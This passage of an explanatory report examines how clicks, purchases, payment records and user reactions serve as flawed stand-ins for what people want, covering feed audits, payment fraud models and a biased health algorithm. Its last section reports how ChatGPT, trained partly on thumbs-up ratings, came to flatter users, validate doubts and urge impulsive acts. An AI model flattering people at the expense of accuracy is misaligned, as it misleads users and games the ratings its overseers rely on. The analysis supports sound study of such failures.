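The model is theoretical, and its numbers do not describe any actual app. It assumes that a person's real wishes are those of the reflective self. Not everyone will accept this, since a tired person may really want an evening of idle scrolling. The model also assumes that users know, on average, what a visit will do for them. If they underestimate p, they may keep coming back even though the visits leave them worse off, and the platform would not even have their sudden departure as a warning.

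### Predicting an act and inferring a wish

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) argues that the same difficulty arises far beyond social media. It gives the example of a hypothetical smart pantry that learns what its owner eats and reorders it. The owner has limited a weakness for Doritos by buying only a few small bags. The pantry replaces them with large bags, then more large bags, and the owner eats far more than they want to. Each prediction may be accurate, but the pantry also changes the behavior it learns from. Every extra bag leads to more eating, which then makes the order look right in the log.

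The authors call this an inversion problem because the goal depends on an unmeasured mental state, which the builders have to infer by working backwards from behavior. They compare it to sonar. A submarine receives only the times at which echoes return, and converting these to distances requires knowing how temperature, pressure and salinity affect the speed of sound in water. Recording more echoes does not replace that knowledge. Similarly, more clicks improve predictions of clicks, but inferring what people want also requires a theory of how their wants lead to clicks.

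Careful curation does not remove this problem, because experts' labels have it too. A model that learns to read X-rays usually learns from what radiologists wrote, although its builders want the radiologists' best judgment. *The Inversion Problem* cites evidence that radiologists may make up to 25 percent more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning, and reports no known medical model that takes fatigue into account. In baseball, the rulebook defines the strike zone as a rectangle, but umpires actually call an irregular oval that is shorter and wider. A robot umpire trained on millions of their calls would reproduce the oval very precisely.

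Quick, unthinking behavior is not always misleading. The essay grants that automatic responses can be better than deliberate ones in familiar situations, where people have had practice. It also considers partial solutions worthwhile, and suggests surveying a small sample of users about what they really want, learning how their answers relate to their behavior, and applying that relationship to similar users and items. If 50-year-old pantry owners regret their Doritos and teenage athletes don't, the pantry can treat the two groups differently without surveying everyone. This works only as long as the relationship stays the same, and it assumes that survey answers reflect what people want more accurately than their eating does.

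### Why behavior alone cannot decide

Inferring what people want from their behavior requires an assumption about how their wants lead to actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behavior by itself cannot separate what people want from the mistakes they make in pursuing it. In their model, an observer sees only a person's actions. Those actions come from a reward function, which measures how good each outcome is for that person, and a planner, which turns the reward function into actions, mistakes included.

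A guest who eats a whole bowl of chips could be doing so for several reasons. The most natural explanation is that they want to eat less but have poor self-control. They could also be perfectly rational and value eating every last chip, or hate chips and always do the opposite of what they want, or have no preferences and simply follow a fixed script. Whether the host should refill the bowl depends on which explanation is right, but an observer couldn't rule any of them out from the guest's behavior, even by knowing what the guest would do in every possible situation.

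Armstrong and Mindermann showed that favoring the simplest explanation of a person's behavior doesn't help identify what the person wants. They measured the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that expresses it. A reward function and a planner together generate the person's behavior, so no such pair can be much simpler than the behavior itself. The strange explanations come very close to that minimum. For example, the one in which the person is perfectly rational needs only a description of the behavior plus a short rule that whatever the person does is good. The natural explanation is probably longer, because it must also specify which actions are mistakes.

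Breaking the tie requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which define what counts as a preference and what counts as an error. The Bradley–Terry formula from reward modeling, for example, assumes that people choose the better option more often than not and make fewer mistakes as the difference between the options grows. Other possible assumptions are that people's considered statements outrank their impulses, that regret is a sign of error, or that slow choices are more reliable than rushed ones. People use such assumptions all the time to understand one another, and the theorem doesn't show that preferences are unknowable. It does mean that the missing information has to come from outside the log, however long the log is.

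### Quick and slow choices on Facebook

Some experimental evidence supports the idea that slow choices are more reliable. *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) compared two Facebook algorithms. News Feed ranks friends' posts by how likely the user is to engage with them, and users react to these posts fairly automatically as they scroll. People You May Know suggests new friends based on how likely the user is to connect with them, and people choose friends more deliberately.

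In the United States, News Feed was less likely to show white users the posts of their Black friends. In India, it was less likely to show Muslim users the posts of their Hindu friends, and *The Inversion Problem* describes the same pattern for Hindu users with Muslim friends. The differences remained after the researchers controlled for users' interest in their friends' posts. Users said they valued posts from both groups about equally. The researchers detected no such bias in People You May Know.

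The two algorithms differ in more than how fast people respond to them, so the audit can't show on its own that speed is responsible. A laboratory experiment makes that explanation more likely. Participants chose among movie reviews, and the researchers rushed a random share of the participants. According to a brief from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, participants favored their own group more when rushed, and a recommendation algorithm trained on the rushed choices was more biased than both one trained on the unrushed choices and the participants' own responses. A model can thus amplify systematic label error, as in the earlier reinforcement learning example, where a 73 percent majority among labelers became near certainty.

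### What Twitter users said about their feeds

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users and collected the first ten posts that the platform's engagement-based algorithm would have shown each of them, along with the ten latest posts from accounts they followed. They then asked the users about each post, in random order, including whether they wanted to see posts like it. The second set came only from accounts that users had chosen to follow, so comparing the two sets separated the algorithm's effect from the effect of users' own choices.

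The table gives the difference, in standard deviations, between the algorithm's posts and the latest posts. A standard deviation measures how much users typically differed from one another.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger that authors expressed, all posts | +0.47 |
| Anger that authors expressed, political posts | +0.75 |
| Strength of political leaning | +0.24 |
| Hostility between political sides | +0.24 |
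| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader's opinion of their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants such posts, all posts | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such posts, political posts | −0.18 |

These effects are small to moderate. For example, the share of posts that expressed hostility toward the other political side rose from 8.5 to 11.6 percent, according to the averages in Milli and colleagues' 2023 preprint. Readers felt angrier, sadder and more anxious after the algorithm's posts, but also happier.

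When asked what they wanted, users rated the algorithm's posts slightly higher overall than the latest posts, but rated its political posts lower. On a scale from −1 (no) to 1 (yes), the averages were 0.526 for the algorithm's posts and 0.507 for the latest ones. For political posts alone, they were 0.465 and 0.519. These averages suggest that users preferred the algorithm's non-political posts to the latest non-political ones, but the inference is rough because the political figures leave out users who had no political posts in one of the feeds.

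Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement-based feed. Their behavior therefore seems to agree with what they say they want for most posts, but contradicts it for political posts. The error is concentrated in one category, like the wrong labels on justified refusals in the earlier example, so a platform that looked only at overall satisfaction would miss it.

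Ranking by stated preferences has drawbacks too. The researchers reordered each user's roughly 20 posts by what the user had said about them. The top ten were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's choices, but almost entirely because they included fewer posts from the other political side and less hostility toward the user's own side. Hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. On Facebook, by contrast, stated preferences reduced favoritism toward the user's own race or religion. Milli and colleagues suggest that political favoritism may be partly deliberate, in which case asking people for their considered views will not remove it. They also note that a larger pool might have contained civil posts from the other side that users would have welcomed.

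The audit covered a single moment, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. It also doesn't show whether using a different feed for weeks would change how people feel or act.

### Three feeds on Bluesky

William Brady and colleagues tested this in an experiment that *Nature* published in 2026. They used Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders design feeds, so they could build their own algorithms. According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, they randomly assigned 2,000 American users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, and another showed the latest posts first. The third, called "diversified extremity", reduced the influence of the small number of extreme users who post the most.

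The engagement feed contained about 37 percent more moral outrage and political content than the latest-first feed before the election, and nearly 80 percent more after it. Its users came to think that their network was more hostile to the other political side, but they did not post, like or share significantly more or less than users of the other feeds. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) reports that they also did not interact more with toxic posts or with moral and emotional ones. Hardly anyone in the experiment interacted with such posts.

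If most participants ignored outrage, as these null results suggest, the signals that pushed it up the feed must have come mainly from other people. Kellogg Insight attributes those signals to small groups at the fringes of the network, who both write the extreme posts and react to them. This is the kind of selection bias Meng described. People who enjoy a political fight are much more likely to leave a record than people who scroll past, so an algorithm that learns from pooled reactions will show everyone what the first group likes. This problem needs a different remedy from poor self-control because the majority's own behavior didn't cause it.

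After the election, users of the diversified feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did. That counts against the common claim that platforms must choose between civil content and satisfied users. Still, two months may be too short for habits to change, Bluesky's users lean left, and the researchers' engagement algorithm imitated commercial ones. The lack of significant change in posting, liking and sharing is also weak evidence about time spent, which many platforms care about most.

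### Some behavior is better evidence than other behavior

Research on X (formerly Twitter) also provides evidence on which actions match people's values. For *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users in the fall of 2024 how important they found 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and the protection of nature. A language model then identified the values expressed by posts in their feeds. The researchers compared the two rankings using a correlation that is 1 if the orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

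People's values correlated moderately with those in posts from the accounts they followed (0.30 on average), but negatively with the values the algorithm promoted from among those posts (−0.15). The latter correlation was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans, and in a replication it was slightly positive for Republicans. A feed can therefore be misaligned with one group of users and roughly neutral for another.

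Users' own likes and reposts matched their values about as well as their choice of accounts did, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. Replies hardly matched their values, with correlations of 0.06 for Republicans and −0.07 for Democrats, probably because people often reply to argue. X is known to give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so its algorithm may rely most on the least reliable of the three signals. This finding also complicates a suggestion in *The Inversion Problem* that builders could rely more on deliberate actions, such as commenting. An angry reply may take more thought than a like and still be worse evidence of what the writer wants to see. Epstein and colleagues had labeled engagement data from only 149 participants, and they say their explanation still needs a causal test.

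Other evidence shows fair agreement between stated preferences and behavior. Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, examined January–June 2026 records from a mobile news app whose users can select the categories that interest them. For 77 percent of 698 users, the category in which they opened the most articles was among those they had selected. Much of this agreement would be expected by chance, because many users select popular categories. The figure was 62 percent when Park randomly swapped selections among users, and 55 percent when Park replaced each user's selections with the same number of random categories, weighted by popularity.

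A stricter test compared the categories each user selected with the three they read most. It divided the number of categories on both lists by the number on at least one, and the average was 0.23. If a user selected three categories and only one was among the three they read most, the score would be 0.2. Among users with at least five clicks, the average was 0.30, so sparse records explain only part of the mismatch.

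Park does not treat either list as the correct one. A reader who selected science but mostly opened political news may have weak self-control, or may have used the app during an eventful six months. The app's design also affects clicks, since 65 percent of them came from headline sections, and a prominent headline attracts people with all sorts of interests. A click in these records shows only that someone opened an article, not that they read it. What people say is a reasonable guide to their main interest. Clicks add detail about the rest, though some of that detail reflects what was on the screen rather than taste.

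### What shop records contain

Purchases ought to be better evidence than any of these actions, because they cost money. But there is much less evidence on how often they mislead than there is for social media, where researchers have randomized people's feeds and asked them about individual posts. For shops, researchers mostly have to rely on what public datasets contain, such as star ratings, and can seldom ask customers a month later whether they are glad they bought something.

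Most clicks in an online shop do not lead to a purchase. A public dataset from Retailrocket, covering about four and a half months at one online store, contains 2.66 million product views, 69,332 additions to a cart and 22,457 purchases, or about one purchase for every 119 views. Views without a purchase can still reflect interest, since a shopper who compares ten kettles may like several and need only one. But if a shop trains its ranking on clicks, a kettle that many people open because its photograph is puzzling will count as a success even if nobody buys it.

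In *Denoising Implicit Feedback for Recommendation*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2021) tried to count false positives, which are recorded actions that suggest a person liked an item when they did not. For books on Amazon and businesses on Yelp, they counted an interaction as a false positive if the person rated the item below three stars out of five. For a Norwegian news site, they counted clicks where the reader stayed less than ten seconds. By these rules, about 7 percent of the Amazon records, 16 percent of the Yelp records and 59 percent of the news clicks were false positives. The definitions differ too much for an exact comparison, but the order is what one would expect if people choose more carefully when they are paying.

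An error rate of 7 percent would do little harm if the errors were random. By the rule for random flips, builders could make up for it with about 1.35 times as many labels. But disappointment is unlikely to be random. Products with flattering photographs or exaggerated descriptions probably cause more of it, and a model that counts every sale as a success would learn to promote those products. The 7 percent also covers only buyers who left a rating, and they may be unusually pleased or annoyed.

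Returning a purchase is also a sign of regret, and it takes more effort than leaving a bad review. The National Retail Federation, an American trade group, estimated in 2025 that customers would return 19.3 percent of that year's online sales. This figure, too, is hard to translate into an error rate. Someone who orders a coat in two sizes and sends one back has made no mistake, and someone who regrets buying a cheap gadget may keep it because returning it is too much trouble. Returns and ratings also don't show whether customers want to be shown more of the same, which is what Milli and colleagues asked Twitter users. A customer can be delighted with a new mattress and not want to see another one for ten years.

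## Do payment records make better models?

Purchases are weak evidence of what people want, but that doesn't matter when a model only has to predict payments. Several payment companies and banks have trained foundation models (large pretrained models adapted to many tasks) on their customers' transactions. These models detect fraud and predict loan defaults better than the systems they were compared with, although pretraining on raw records explains only part of the gain. Payment records cause more trouble when someone uses them to measure something else, as the designers of one American health algorithm did.

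### How a model reads a payment

Payments are stored as rows in a table, with columns such as time, amount and merchant. To turn them into something like a text, a company groups the rows by customer or card, puts them in order and converts each row into tokens. *PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov et al., 2026) describes how the digital bank Revolut does this. Every field becomes a key, a value and a time. If the bank emailed a customer one evening, for example, the key is "channel", the value is "email", and the time is a set of numbers showing how long ago the event happened and where it fell in the day, week and month. Revolut sorts amounts into ranges, so the token for a large payment shows that it was larger than most others instead of spelling out its digits.

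Pretraining then uses a task whose answers are already in the log. Revolut hides some tokens, and sometimes whole events, and trains its model to fill them in. Visa's models predict a card's next transaction from its earlier ones. One of them, *TransactionGPT* (2025), picks the right merchant out of 3 million about a third of the time.

Ant International, which processes payments for merchants across Asia and elsewhere, pretrains its model with a matching task. *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the model, which has about 7 billion parameters and has run in the company's payment system since June 2026. The model is given the first part of a payment history and has to match it with a statistical summary of what happened next. The wrong summaries come from histories with a similar overall level of activity, so the model can't find the right one from activity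 level alone. The task covers the histories of users, cards and devices. A separate part of the model learns from the connections between users.

This pretraining uses no fraud labels, but the fraudulent payments are still in the log. In one history, a payer whose payment was rejected tried a different card, then a different card and device, and succeeded two minutes after the first attempt. After pretraining, the model's internal representations largely separated people who dodge fraud checks this way from people who build up a routine-looking account before misusing it. Removing dishonest behavior from the data would have removed the patterns most useful for detecting fraud.

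A smaller labeled set then adapts the model to a task. The labels might record whether a payment was fraudulent, whether a borrower defaulted within a year, or which product a customer took up. Revolut either leaves the pretrained model unchanged and trains a simple formula on its output, or trains additional weights equal to 2 to 4 percent of the model's size.

### How much of the gain comes from pretraining?

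Ant's researchers compared their pretrained model with an identical one that started from random weights. They measured *recall*, here the share of all fraud that was in the 0.5 percent of payments a model ranked as riskiest. On one large online marketplace, the pretrained model reached 8.3 percent with a quarter of the labels, while the model without pretraining reached 7.8 percent with all of them. On a mixed group of merchants, the figures were 10.2 and 8.1 percent. The 0.5-point difference on the marketplace is small compared with the 1.8 points by which the recall of the model without pretraining typically varied between training runs.

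The result was much clearer for AlipayHK, a Hong Kong payment service with only 732 positive examples in its training set. The pretrained model reached 28 percent recall with a tenth of the labels, while the model without pretraining reached 10 percent with all of them. AlipayHK also had the longest histories, averaging 126 events per payment. The mixed group of merchants averaged 8, and more than three quarters of its payments had no history.

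The pretraining task mattered as much as the records. Han, Jiang and colleagues tried three other published pretraining tasks with the same data, network and computing budget. In several cases, the pretrained model did worse than a model without pretraining. For example, with all the AlipayHK labels, two of the three tasks led to a recall of 6 to 7 percent, compared with 10 percent without pretraining.

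Adding a second source of records also had mixed results. The researchers pretrained one model on the marketplace's records, one on the mixed merchants' records, and one on an equal mixture of the two. They then fine-tuned each on both businesses. The table gives recall, then average precision, both as percentages. Average precision is higher when the model ranks fraudulent payments above honest ones.

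| Business and share of labels | No pretraining | Own records | Other business's records | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketplace, 10% | 4.8 / 0.31 | 6.0 / 0.40 | 6.0 / 0.37 | 6.5 / 0.33 |
| Marketplace, 25% | 5.7 / 0.36 | 7.9 / 0.44 | 8.7 / 0.47 | 8.0 / 0.45 |
| Mixed merchants, 10% | 4.7 / 0.35 | 6.1 / 0.49 | 8.7 / 0.58 | 7.2 / 0.43 |
| Mixed merchants, 25% | 5.0 / 0.41 | 7.9 / 0.51 | 6.9 / 0.43 | 9.1 / 0.64 |

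Any pretraining was better than none. But with 10 percent of the labels, replacing half of a business's own records with records from the other business lowered average precision for both businesses, even though recall rose. With 25 percent of the labels, the mixture beat the business's own records on both measures. For the mixed merchants with few labels, the marketplace's records alone worked best, perhaps because its histories are nearly four times as long. Individual results may be partly due to chance, since recall in similar experiments varied by about 0.5 to 2 points between runs. The comparison also held the training budget fixed, so it doesn't show the effect of adding the second source without removing any of the first.

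Results from Revolut and Visa suggest that much of the improvement comes from sources other than pretraining. Revolut's medium-sized model, with 100 million parameters, scored 98 percent higher than the bank's previous system on a measure of how well a model identifies the few borrowers who default, but only 13 percent higher than the same network without pretraining. These figures imply that the network without pretraining scored about 75 percent higher than the old system. It used the same detailed event histories, so the records were valuable as information about each customer even without pretraining on billions of other people's events.

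Visa's results are similar. Yeh, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *TREASURE*, trained a model on about 6 billion transactions to predict both the next payment and a label that marks abnormal behavior. Unlike Ant, Visa included this label from the start. On an in-house score where the deployed system counts as 1, the full model reached 2.12, which Visa reports as a 111 percent improvement. A version trained on the label alone reached 1.96, so predicting payments as well improved detection by about 8 percent.

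Even that gain depended on how the company weighted the tasks. Simply adding up the errors on all the predictions lowered the score to 1.88, worse than using the label alone. Giving every prediction equal influence lowered it to 0.18. The abundant data helped only when the scarce label had the most influence, and the best version ensured this by reducing the influence of any prediction whose error was larger than the error on the label.

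Expert knowledge also mattered. The best version of *TransactionGPT* used about 400 features that Visa's engineers had designed for detecting anomalies, and it scored 22.5 percent above the production model. Simpler versions given only basic transaction data scored about 90 percent below the production model. At Ant, by contrast, payment histories alone gave a recall of 4.3 percent, compared with 0.3 percent for engineered features alone. Ant's best result, 10.1 percent, came from combining both with data on the connections between users. The difference between the companies may be partly due to the length of the histories, since Visa's model was given only eight transactions at a time in this test.

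### Labels that arrive late or never

Most fraud labels come from chargebacks, in which a cardholder disputes a payment and the bank reverses it. The label may arrive weeks or months after the payment, and it can be wrong. Some customers dispute purchases they really made, and others never notice a small fraudulent charge.

Declined payments are a harder problem because they produce no chargebacks, so nobody finds out whether they were fraudulent. Suppose a model declines 100 of 1,000 payments at a new kind of shop, and 40 of those were fraudulent. Another 9 fraudulent payments get through. The records then contain 900 completed payments with 9 chargebacks, a fraud rate of 1 percent, when the true rate is 4.9 percent. A new model trained on these records would learn that such shops are fairly safe. If the company instead labels every declined payment as fraud, the rate becomes 10.9 percent,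 and the 60 honest customers the old model turned away count as evidence that it was right to decline them. This selection bias is hard to detect because the model's own decisions cause it.

Ant's online test, which ran from June 8 to October 14, 2026, dealt with this in its first stage. The company randomly assigned payments to the new model or to one of two production models, a neural network and an older decision-tree model called XGB-Online. For the first eight weeks, all three models scored card payments without intervening, so Ant could see whether the payments they would have stopped were fraudulent. Among the 0.5 percent of payments that each ranked as riskiest, the new model caught 29.8 percent of the risky transactions, the neural network 16.5 percent and XGB-Online 7.4 percent. Getting these labels meant letting through fraud that the company might have prevented. Ant still couldn't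 learn the outcome of payments that something else declined, such as the cardholder's bank.

In the second stage, each model could intervene in 0.5 percent of payments. For card payments, the new model's chargeback rate by value was 28.3 percent lower than XGB-Online's, or 26.1 percent lower after adjusting for differences in dates. The first-stage results imply a reduction of about this size. If each model stopped the same share of fraud as it caught in the first stage, the new model would let through 70.2 percent of fraud and XGB-Online 92.6 percent, so the new model would let through 24 percent less. This agreement is good evidence that the difference measured in the first stage was real.

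Across all the payment businesses Ant evaluated, the new model's loss rate was 37.88 percent lower than XGB-Online's. This rate counts the money lost after the company has recovered what it can from disputes. The new model's loss rate was also 24 percent lower than the neural network's, which is a more demanding comparison. Ant counted only outcomes received by October 25, eleven days after the test ended, so many chargebacks for the last payments had probably not arrived yet. This affected all three groups, and random assignment makes a large distortion unlikely. The gap could still change if one model is especially good at stopping the kinds of fraud that customers notice quickly.

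In all four studies, companies report on their own systems, often without absolute figures. Only Ant's reports a randomized test on live payments, and Visa's results for TREASURE come from past data. Ant also compared the published approaches on a shared dataset of synthetic card transactions from IBM. Its model caught 83 percent of the fraud in the riskiest 0.5 percent of payments, compared with 72 percent for PRAGMA. PRAGMA was slightly ahead in the riskiest 0.1 percent, with 38 percent to 36.

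### Where scale did little

Revolut pretrained PRAGMA on 24 billion events from 26 million customers. It removed no outliers but left out older records, because products and habits change and outdated patterns might skew the model. The benefit of a larger model varied widely by task. The table shows how much each size improved on the bank's earlier systems, using recall for fraud and a separate measure of accuracy for each other task.

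| Task | 10 million parameters | 100 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting loan defaults | +70% | +98% | +130% |
| Detecting fraud | +33% | +66% | +65% |
| Recommending products | +11% | +32% | +41% |
| Recognizing recurring payments | +5% | +6% | +6% |
| Predicting whether a customer will be profitable | −1% | 0% | +2% |

For recurring payments, making the model a hundred times larger made little difference, and pretraining added only 0.6 percent. Monthly subscriptions follow a simple pattern, so a small model may already learn most of it. At Visa, larger models also brought diminishing returns, but more training data kept improving the results.

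In *CADENCE*, Wu and Huang (2026) predicted recurring payments from far less data. Their company, Slope, lends to small businesses. A language model first labeled each of 47 million bank transactions with the other party and the type of payment, and a network with only 2.7 million parameters then learned to predict the date of the next payment. Its predictions were right to within a day 93 percent more often than those of Slope's previous method, which looks for regular cycles. Using them in credit decisions would allow 18 percent more approvals at the same loss rate. The results show that a small model can do well when it doesn't have to work out from scratch, for example, that a certain company processes payrolls. They don't show that the small labeled set is better than Revolut's 24 billion events, because the two companies set different tasks and compared their models with different systems.

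*CADENCE* also contains an unusually clear case of systematic label error. An early version looked 90 days ahead and labeled anything later as "no further payment". Three calendar months last 89 to 92 days, so 70 percent of on-time quarterly payments fell outside the limit and were mislabeled. The model learned this error, and in all 46 test cases where a regular quarterly payment arrived on schedule, it rated "no further payment" as more likely than any single day. After Wu and Huang extended the limit to 200 days, the model's average probability for "no further payment" in such cases fell from 61 to 5 percent.

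PRAGMA scored 47 percent lower than the bank's existing system at detecting money laundering. Launderers move money through several accounts, each of which may look ordinary. PRAGMA reads one customer's history at a time, while the existing system also uses information about how customers are connected. Ostroukhov and colleagues add that the bank already had enough labeled cases for the existing system to learn well without pretraining. They tested PRAGMA with only a simple formula on top of the unchanged model, so fine-tuning might have narrowed the gap. But adding more separate histories would still not show who paid whom. Ant's model includes these connections, and leaving them out cut its recall from 10.1 to 5.5 percent in a test on payment risk, although the results varied considerably between runs.

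### When spending stood in for illness

In all these cases, the companies wanted to predict something that the records eventually show, such as a default or a chargeback. The best-known failure involving payment records is a health algorithm that predicted medical spending when its users wanted to know about illness. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined this commercial system's inputs, predictions and outcomes together, which researchers can rarely do.

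American health systems used the algorithm to choose patients for programs that provide extra nurses and appointments to people with complex needs. By industry estimates, such tools were applied to about 200 million people a year. At the hospital in the study, the program automatically selected patients who scored above the 97th percentile and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration. The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015.

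Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they averaged 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. NIHCM's *Research Insights* describes a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients from below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

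The algorithm's task was to predict future costs, and models of this kind do that equally well for Black and white patients, according to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*. But spending was lower for Black patients than for equally ill white patients. PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients* attributes this partly to unequal access to care and long-standing distrust of health providers. The hospital's averages fit that explanation. Black patients had fewer outpatient visits per year than white patients (4.3 compared with 4.9) but nearly twice as many emergency visits. They cost more overall ($8,442 a year compared with $7,540), but they also had more chronic conditions, so the cost per condition was roughly $4,400 for Black patients and $6,300 for white patients.

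A low bill could therefore mean that a patient was healthy or that a sick patient had not received care, and the algorithm treated both as a sign of low need. The bias came from using predicted costs to decide who needed help. An insurer could have used the same predictions to forecast next year's budget without this problem.

Cost was still an understandable choice. Sick people usually cost more to treat, and Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* quotes Obermeyer as saying that cost is available in many datasets and "you don't need to do any cleaning". More records would not have removed the bias. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that when the researchers took their findings to the algorithm's manufacturer, it found the same bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients, about 70 times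 as many as in the original study.

The researchers and the manufacturer changed the label, retraining the algorithm to predict a combination of costs and health, including the number of active chronic conditions. HealthExec reports that this reduced the bias, measured as the number of extra chronic conditions that Black patients had at the same score, by 84 percent (Chicago Booth gives 86). The new label is still imperfect because doctors can only record conditions in patients they see, so people with poor access to care may look healthier than they are.

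Finding such a problem may not take much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tested a method for comparing possible labels on health records. A sample of 1,024 patients, 3 percent of those available and balanced by race, was enough to identify which of three labels (total costs, avoidable costs or active chronic conditions) would produce the least bias. Someone still had to suggest chronic conditions as an alternative to costs and record them.

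### Better predictions for whose benefit?

The payment models predict better than the systems they replaced, but their tests provide little evidence of whether a model trained on such records would pursue the right goal. Ant's model produces a risk score, and the company's rules decide what to do with it. Losses and chargebacks don't count the honest customers whose payments the system stops. Average precision was below 1 percent for all three businesses in Ant's tests with few labels, which suggests that most of the payments the model ranked as risky were legitimate. The company imposed the 0.5 percent limit that caps the number of people affected; the model did not learn it.

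One of Revolut's tests comes closer to the problem in the health algorithm. The bank used PRAGMA to choose which message would best win back customers who had abandoned a credit application. On one measure of how well it targeted the messages, the model scored 164 percent higher than the bank's earlier system. Ostroukhov and colleagues describe opening such a message as a proxy for resuming the application and eventually taking out a loan. Some of those customers were probably interrupted and would welcome a reminder, while others had decided that they couldn't afford the loan. The measure counts both as successes if they respond. To tell them apart, the bank would need to know how the loans turned out, which it can't learn from opened messages or completed applications.

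## What happened when companies trained assistants on users' reactions?

Companies that make chatbots and coding assistants have much the same problem as Revolut. They quickly see whether a user puts a heart on a reply or keeps a suggested edit, but they seldom learn whether the advice was sound or the code still worked a year later. OpenAI, Meta and Cursor have all used such reactions as a measure of success when training public assistants, and have published accounts of what happened. Users mostly reacted better to the new models, but the models also developed behaviors their builders didn't want. Many of these behaviors came from systematic errors in the reactions, which more data would not have removed.

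### A flattering ChatGPT

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Two days later, the company tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. The next day it began restoring the previous version. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the incident.

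OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the training. The company fine-tunes a pretrained model on good answers, then applies reinforcement learning with several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the reply. The relative weights of these rewards shape the model's behavior. The April update added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes to the model's memory of users and fresher data.

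OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone but may have contributed to sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. It believes the changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down data probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favor agreeable replies. OpenAI did not publish an experiment that removed one change at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much this data contributed.

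An invented example shows how changes that pass separate tests can fail together. Suppose the primary reward scores an honest reply 1 point above a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the difference 0.4 points toward flattery. Any one change leaves the honest reply 0.6 points ahead, but all three together put the flattering reply 0.2 points ahead. If the model was at first equally likely to write either reply, the formula for training with a KL penalty, with β at 0.1, makes the honest reply about 400 times as likely as the flattering one after any single change. After all three, the flattering reply is about 7 times as likely.

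OpenAI tested the combined model and got good results, but its offline tests didn't measure sycophancy. Its A/B test, which compared two versions live on different groups of users, suggested that people liked the new model. Such tests rely on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and the new reward had already trained the model to earn thumbs-up ratings. If those ratings favor flattery, they bias both the training and the test toward it.

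Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, though none named sycophancy as the problem. The company released it anyway because users had reacted well, and later called this "the wrong call". Here a few informed judgments were better evidence than a much larger number of user reactions. This is only one case, though, and OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers have had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine.

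The forum post *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users instead of helping them* concludes more generally that a model could become better at retaining users even if nobody ever trained it on users' behavior. Reinforcement learning keeps changes that raise a score, and a company does the same by hand when it releases only the updates that do well on user retention. This selection is much weaker than training, since OpenAI had made only five major updates to GPT-4o in a year, while a training run takes thousands of steps. But it would add to any bias that the training had already introduced.

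The trouble may also have started before the April update. According to The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint from the New York Times, OpenAI's leaders received many puzzling emails in March from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. This suggests that the new reward made an existing tendency worse. Thumbs ratings may still have contributed to that earlier tendency, because OpenAI said in its first statement that it generally uses such feedback to shape its models.

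OpenAI now treats behavior problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good, and it promised to add tests for sycophancy. In its first statement, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction would be closer to the intended objective, but it is hard to measure. Return visits are the obvious substitute, but using them would reward a habit-forming chatbot as well as a useful one.

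Experts told Fortune (2025) that a full solution would need larger changes to how companies develop and train models. In October 2026, PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér* described OpenAI as still working to make ChatGPT contradict users when they are wrong. Some users complain that the flattery is as bad as ever, but five tests in TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* led to a different conclusion.

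### Hearts and goodbyes

Meta's experiment with hearts gives clearer evidence about cause, because Han and colleagues trained three models that differed only in how much the hearts counted. All three started from the same 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, Meta's language model. In all three, the helpfulness reward had a weight of 0.7 and the safety reward a weight of 0.3, and both rewards were learned from expert annotators' judgments. The predicted probability of a heart had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Meta then randomly assigned users to one of the models and recorded at least a million prompts for each.

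| Measure | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
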